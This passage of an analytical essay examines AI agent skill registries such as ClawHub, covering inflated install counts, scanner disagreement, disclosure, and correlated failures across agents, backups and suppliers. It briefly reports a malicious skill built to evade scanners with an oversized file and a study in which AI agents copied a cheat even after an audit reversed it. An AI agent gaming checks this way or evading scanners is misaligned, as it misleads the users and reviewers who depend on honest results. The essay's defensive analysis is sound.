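Showing how many people still use a skill would be more informative than showing its total downloads, because the number would fall when people stopped using it. ClawHub has moved away from doing this. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Telemetry* described the install count as a measure of current use, based on full snapshots of users' installed skills. By November, *Telemetry* defined it as the number of logged-in users who had ever reported installing the skill. Uninstalling doesn't lower that number, so if 15,000 of a skill's 20,000 users removed it after a data leak, the count would still be 20,000.

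The new method collects less information about users' machines, so there is a trade-off with privacy. No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing active use changes what people install.

### Making sure the popularity is real

Silverfort pushed its test skill to the top of its category because ClawHub's download counter required no login, had no rate limit and counted repeat downloads, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*. The current install count includes each logged-in user only once, so one account can't inflate it.

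It doesn't stop someone with many accounts. If fake installs cost as much as the cheapest fake GitHub stars, 1,000 of them would cost about $100. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans fake accounts, paid engagement and other ways of inflating the numbers, but ClawHub has to detect violations before it can enforce the ban. Detection would have to be fast, because most fake-star campaigns on GitHub lasted less than ten days.

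ClawHub has also made it harder to impersonate a trusted publisher. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a plugin whose name includes an organisation must come from an account with access to that organisation. Publishers can't add labels such as "verified" or "official" to their own skills. Plugin publishers can link a package to a GitHub repository, which lets ClawHub confirm where a release came from.

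In June 2026, OpenClaw announced that every published skill would come with a Skill Card, a standard summary designed by the chip company NVIDIA. It shows who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what the security scan found. ClawHub verifies these details itself.

Knowing the publisher helps users avoid impostors, but an honest publisher can still make a mistake or lose control of an account. Drift's customers, for example, knew who supplied it. Users also need to receive the same file that the registry checked. In April, GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026) warned that OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing that check.

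### What scanning still misses

ClawHub now holds each new release until automated checks pass, which protects even users who read nothing. When OpenClaw announced the reforms, the checks used three scanners: VirusTotal for known malware, a static analyser for dangerous code patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector for risks such as hidden instructions. An AI system called ClawScan weighs their findings and gives a final verdict.

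The scanners rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared their results on 67,453 skills and found that 82% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. Some of this disagreement is inevitable, because SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills and VirusTotal only 8%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged everything that VirusTotal did, only 16% of the skills flagged by either would have been flagged by both; the actual share was 9%.

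ClawScan classified 206 skills as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. A warning on 38% of the catalogue is easy to ignore. The verdicts also can't show which scanner is most accurate, because ClawScan receives the scanners' results as input.

Comparison with human reviewers is a better test. Xiong and Zhang had two people review a sample of skills. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, while VirusTotal flagged 25% and the static analyser 22%. These rates come from a small pool of skills, and the reviewers were looking for any serious concern, not just malware.

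Attackers can also design skills to avoid detection. One malicious skill that Unit 42 found before the June reforms included a file so large that scanners were likely to skip it. Checking the financial-advice skill's published files also could not reveal what it would later fetch from its publisher's website.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* acknowledges that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety and advises users to judge for themselves. But its list of things to check includes downloads and stars, so it still directs cautious users to popularity figures.

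### Publishing the reasons behind a choice

Thousands of adoptions of an AI agent can stem from a single recommendation, so a download count would mislead people less if the registry also showed how many separate tests supported the agent.

Disclosing failed tests matters as much as disclosing successful ones. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and each independent test is right 70% of the time. If ten laboratories test the agent and seven of them fail it, the chance that it is good is about 3%. If only the three that passed it publish their results, readers will think the chance is 93%. A registry could reduce this problem by asking testers to register each test before they run it, so that missing results are visible.

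In cascade models, a single public test can make people use their own information again. In Vaid's study, AI agents copied a cheat less often when a note said that an audit had reversed its acceptance, but most still copied it. Nobody seems to have tested whether showing the number of separate evaluations changes which skill people or agents choose.

Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries should show which version a reviewer examined, when, and whether the review was an automated scan or a human inspection. This would help users notice that a favourable review was out of date, or that several endorsements came from the same scan.

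Published test results are still rare for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had safety reports on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Some companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but buyers can't learn from those.

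Removals and incidents should be public too, since people who already installed a skill may not learn it is dangerous if it just disappears from the registry. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes how owners can see why ClawHub has hidden their skills, but it mentions no public list of removals with reasons. A useful notice would name the affected versions and reach everyone who had installed them.

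OpenClaw published the scan results for all 67,453 ClawHub skills so that outsiders could study them. But Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of skill files became inaccessible between March and June, which makes it harder to examine skills that have disappeared.

Incident-reporting laws help adopters only indirectly. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Neither requirement is aimed at small add-ons, such as a calendar skill written by a hobbyist, and a report to a regulator doesn't automatically reach the people choosing an agent.

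### Showing what agents have in common

Almost all the agents in the index relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among models from different providers. HubSpot's Breeze agents, however, choose a model automatically and support only OpenAI models. A firm that kept Breeze as a backup for ChatGPT might not realise that one OpenAI outage could stop both.

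A software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software, could make such links visible. In May 2026, the G7 cybersecurity working group set out the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems, as France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, announced in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

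A list can still leave out useful information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 lists generated for AI models that developers share on Hugging Face. The lists had the right format but were only moderately complete, and they often omitted safety assessments, technical limitations and intended uses.

A list for an agent would need to name the exact model, each skill and its version, and the outside services it depends on. It would also need regular updates. Of the skills Pandey and colleagues examined that relied on other software, nearly all had at least one component without a fixed version, so a list could be out of date within a day.

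Even a perfect list shows a firm only its own dependencies. A hospital may know which model its booking agent uses but not that every other hospital in the region uses the same one. An insurer or regulator could collect the lists and publish each component's share of the market. This might not change what the hospital buys, since much of the harm from a joint failure falls on others. But it would show regulators where the largest shared risks are and whom to warn when a flaw appears.

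### Objections to disclosure

If a registry combined scans, reviews and test results into a single trust score, adopters could follow it as blindly as they now follow download counts, and publishers would learn how to raise it. Xiong and Zhang tested seven simple features, such as stars, downloads and the number of versions, and found that none consistently predicted which skills would stay on ClawHub, so a score built from such features could soon become misleading. Showing the findings separately would make copying harder, but users would need longer to read them.

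Disclosure can also help attackers by showing them which agents are weakest. Staufer and colleagues answer that their index uses only information that was already public, and that the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks. This is a good defence of the index, but it doesn't cover disclosing a newly discovered flaw that nobody has fixed.

ClawHub's policy on flaws in its own website and servers is a reasonable compromise. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, ClawHub keeps these flaws private by default but discloses them if there is evidence of real harm to users or if users need to act. For dependencies, a regulator could publish how widely firms use a component without naming the firms.

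The most practical objection is that nobody will read the disclosures. There seems to be no published test of whether Skill Cards affect what people install. AI agents could read the cards easily, since a single command retrieves one, but an agent might see a verdict of "Clean" and check nothing further. ClawHub could test the cards' effect by showing them before installation to a random half of users and agents, then comparing what the two halves install. Some of the cards in the test should contain clear warnings, because a card without one gives people little reason to change their minds.

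Disclosure could also work exactly as intended and still leave everyone using the same agent, exposed to any flaw that the tests had missed.

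## How much diversity helps, and at which layer

The obvious way to limit the damage from a flaw that every test missed is to spread users over several agents. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, meaning one that makes all its copies fail. If everyone uses the same agent, there is a 5% chance that everyone fails. If users split equally among four agents with independent flaws, the chance that at least one group fails is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. But more than half of users fail only if at least three of the four agents are flawed, which has a probability of

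4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.05%.

On average, 5% of users fail in both cases. Variety makes failures more common but smaller, so its value depends on how harm grows with the share of users who fail. If harm grows with the square of that share, four agents do 71% less harm on average than one. If a single failure does all the damage, four agents are nearly four times as likely to cause it as one. For example, if a company gave four agents the same customer records, a leak from any one of them could expose all the records.

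A few agents are enough to get most of the benefit. With n equally popular agents, the average squared share of users failing is

0.05² + (0.05 × 0.95) / n.

Going from one agent to two removes half of the harm that variety could ever remove, and going to four removes three quarters.

However, the agents have to be about equally popular. If copying leaves one of the four agents with 70% of users and the other three with 10% each, the chance that more than half of users fail is back to 5%, because that agent's failure alone is enough. By the squared measure, those four agents spread the risk about as well as two equally popular ones.

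The flaws also have to be independent, because even a small common cause removes much of the protection. If there is a 1% chance of a flaw that all four agents share, and each agent's total risk is still 5%, the chance that more than half of users fail rises from 0.05% to about 1%.

### Programs that failed together without copying

Engineers have long hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million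 test cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 tests in a million. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed the same test about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

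Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

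Knight and Leveson's counts show how much variety could help, a benefit they did not rule out. If a group of three programs fails a test whenever at least two of its members do, the average failure rate across all possible groups would be about 37 tests in a million, a nineteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the rate would be about one in a million.

Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper discusses some likely objections, such as that the programmers were students and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

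Independence is also hard to confirm for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming it for such software. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in ten billion runs. Checking that rate would take tens of billions of runs.

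Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used the original specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Some of the excess may reflect hard inputs, as with benchmark questions. With majority voting, 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

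Joint failures were therefore less frequent than among the students' programs, but voting helped less, cutting failures to a third instead of a nineteenth, because more programs failed at once. A group of three fails only when at least two of its programs fail, so the average group's 131 failures all occurred within those 429 tests. On average, about 30% of groups failed each of these tests, compared with 3% in 1986. The frequency of joint failures can be a misleading measure of risk if it leaves out how many programs fail each time.

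The two teams also disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification. Ron and colleagues, using the same specification, trace many of the joint failures to parts of it that are hard or ambiguous. If ambiguity is to blame, clearer instructions might prevent more joint failures than a second vendor would. This seems especially likely for skills, which are mostly written in ordinary language.

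Two different programs can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that switched its signals to red whenever its two programs disagreed. A company could hold a payment when two agents disagree about it. This method requires a safe default, and it doesn't catch a mistake that both agents make.

### What variety can separate at each layer

Knight and Leveson's programmers shared no supplier, but AI agents often do. In November 2026, the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a joint report with Zurich Insurance Group on how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes two dangers. Concentration is the dependence of many firms on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation occurs when separate systems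 behave alike, for instance because they learned from similar data, and so fail in similar ways even without a common outage.

The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that they did not measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost. The interviews are therefore evidence of what people in insurance worry about, and most of the interviewees work for Zurich, which sells insurance. The distinction is still useful, because a second supplier can remove a common dependency without making the two systems reason differently.

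| Layer | Failures that variety can separate | Failures that variety cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A provider's outage, a bad model update, a defect in one model | Hard tasks, false claims in common training text, attacks that work on many models |
| Agent software | A bug or a broken update in one program | A harmful skill that runs on several programs |
| Prompts and skills | A bad instruction in one text | Near-copies under other names, software packages that many skills use |
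| Registry | A manipulated ranking, an outage, a break-in at one registry | A bad skill listed on both registries |
| Cloud | A power or network failure at one company | Wrong answers, stolen access tokens |

Diversifying one layer leaves the risks at the others in place. Suppose the model, the agent software and the cloud each have a 1% chance a month of a failure that hits everyone, for a total risk of about 3%. Spreading users over many models can reduce that to about 2% at best, because everyone still shares the software and the cloud.

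The case for variety is probably stronger for agent software than for the other layers, because a memory bug in one program won't necessarily exist in another, unless one is a fork of the other. A firm that wants variety in skills would first have to check that the two it chooses aren't near-copies.

A second registry is harder to justify. A break-in at either registry reaches only some users if each user sticks to one, but if everyone installs from both, it reaches everyone, and attackers have two places to try.

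### A backup that works when needed

Adding a second provider is the most direct measure for a firm that cannot tolerate an outage. Suppose the main provider is down 0.5% of the time, about 44 hours a year, and an equally reliable backup fails independently. Both would be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of the main provider's outages also took down the backup, perhaps because both rent the same data centre, the firm would be without service for more than four hours a year.

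An untested backup is worse still. If the switch fails one time in five, the firm loses nearly nine hours. Prompts are a likely cause, since a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Cueto reports that Zurich advises companies to test whether they can switch to alternatives, override AI decisions and keep critical activities running. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI is reshaping enterprise resiliency* adds that contracts should require notice of model changes and exit terms that the customer has tested. With that notice, a firm would also know when to check its backup prompts.

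A backup provider may fail if too many firms switch to it at once. If a provider with 80% of the market goes down and all its customers turn to a rival with the other 20%, the rival's load rises fivefold. Unless the rival has enough spare capacity, it may go down too. Firms that need their agents most could pay to reserve capacity, but someone would have to keep servers idle for them.

Switching also does little to correct errors that nobody has noticed. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* warns that if an AI system gives bad answers for days before anyone realises, the people or systems that take over inherit those errors. A firm would need records of what the agent did, so that it could find and undo the affected decisions.

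A backup provider can also create a new risk. If it has standing access to the firm's customer records, the firm has two suppliers that could leak them, even if the firm never uses the backup. The firm can reduce this risk by giving the backup access only during tests and emergencies.

### Slowing updates and installations

Users can get some of the benefits of variety from one agent if its copies don't all change at once. Suppose a developer releases an update to 1% of users on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the third. If a serious fault has a 90% chance of coming to light at each of the first two stages, the average share of users hit by a bad update is

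0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0.1 × 100% = 2.8%.

The chance of a bad update reaching everyone falls from 100% to 1%. An attacker could still defeat the system with a harmful change that stays inactive until the third day.

The staged release also makes most users wait for repairs. If one update in 500 is bad, staging spares about 0.19% of deployments per update on average. If an update fixes a flaw that lets attackers break into 0.1% of unrepaired deployments a day, the delay exposes about the same share to break-ins. Developers should therefore usually release new features slowly and urgent security repairs faster. Even when the average harms are equal, a slow release may be preferable because a bad update sent to everyone does its damage all at once, while break-ins may be spread over time. That advantage disappears if attackers can automate the break-ins.

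This is similar to what worked in Kohli's simulated market, where spreading out trades reduced falls and adding AI providers did not.

Limits on automatic installation are meant to keep skills from spreading without review. A company could let its agents install only from an approved list, fix each skill to a reviewed version, and require a person's consent for anything that handles passwords or money. But a fixed version keeps its flaws until somebody approves a new one, and a busy employee may approve every request, in which case requiring consent adds little.

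Another option is a waiting period, such as a rule that agents never install a release less than a week old. This protects a cautious firm as long as others try the release first. If every firm waited a week, a flaw that appears only in use would go undiscovered until they all installed the release at once. To prevent this, registries would need paid testers or volunteers to go first, and firms could use different waiting periods.

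### Reporting and supervising common suppliers

These measures are easier to target if someone knows where the common dependencies are. One simple statistic for concentration is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares of users. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equally popular suppliers that would be just as concentrated. For the agent with 70% of users and its three small rivals, that number is 1.9. A regulator could calculate it separately for models, agent software and cloud services.

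Regulators should weight each user by the importance of the service it provides, because user shares alone would miss some of the greatest dangers. The CrowdStrike outage, for example, affected less than 1% of Windows machines. The European Central Bank found in November 2026 that the same technology can expose financial institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

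Finance already has some of the necessary rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, assess their dependence on critical ones and test their own resilience (RiskTemplate, *AI Operational Resilience*, 2026). European supervisors can also designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly.

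The United Kingdom has a separate regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then set resilience rules for the services the supplier provides to financial firms, including requirements to run tests and report serious incidents.

Direct supervision makes sense for a dominant supplier because one thorough inspection can protect all its customers, and a single bank has little power to make a giant cloud company change its practices. Both regimes may make such a supplier safer, but neither limits its market share or makes firms spread their business across suppliers.

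The rules also cover only finance, so hospitals and shops that use the same model benefit only indirectly. Supervisors might designate a cloud company or a large model provider, but they are unlikely to designate whoever wrote a small add-on such as a calendar skill. Registries and agent developers are better placed to control these add-ons.

### Who should pay for variety

Variety has drawbacks even when it works. A less popular agent may be less accurate, and a second one needs its own prompts, security reviews and trained staff. Extra versions of a program also take work to maintain, though they have become cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing several versions used to multiply a program's cost, and that language models have greatly reduced the cost of each one.

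Spreading users across somewhat worse agents can reduce average harm if joint failures are harmful enough. Suppose the best agent has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, and users split equally among it and three worse agents, with flaws occurring independently. If harm grows with the square of the share of users whose agent fails, the split does less harm on average than everyone using the best agent, as long as each worse agent's risk is below about 17%. If each has a 10% risk, average harm falls by 45%, although the average share of users whose agent fails rises from 5% to 8.75%.

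Firms that move to the worse agents would still lose more than they gain. If one of 1,000 firms switches from an agent with a 5% risk to one with a 6% risk, it raises its own risk by a fifth. The worst joint failure shrinks by one firm, and most of the benefit goes to the other 999. Firms are therefore unlikely to choose enough variety on their own, except for backups that protect their own operations.

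Insurers have a better reason to care about diversity because they pay many firms' losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each. It expects to pay $50 million whether the firms all use one agent or split equally among the four independent agents with 5% risks. But with one agent, it must keep $1 billion available to be sure of paying every claim, while with four, $500 million is enough 99.95% of the time. If keeping money available costs 5% a year, the split saves the insurer $25 million a year, or $25,000 per firm, which is half of each firm's expected claim. The insurer could therefore offer a large discount to firms that choose less common agents.

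To do this, insurers would need to know which model and software each customer uses. In a report described by Asia Insurance Review, Lockton Re and Armilla urge insurers to check how far their customers depend on the same models. Insurers seem to be at an earlier stage. Cueto cites reporting from August that they were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI.

Some losses would also be too large for private insurers. Cueto reports that the Zurich study suggests public-private schemes, like those for terrorism and natural disasters. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* also calls for collective solutions to concentration and cascading failures. But if taxpayers cover the largest losses for free, firms and suppliers have even less reason to prevent them.

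A fairer scheme would charge the largest suppliers a fee that rises with the number of critical services depending on them. These suppliers profit from being the common choice, and they control the updates that can make many customers fail at once. They would pass some of the fee on to customers, which would make smaller rivals more attractive. The fee should be lower for suppliers that release updates in stages and can show that their customers can switch away, since both reduce the harm from a failure.
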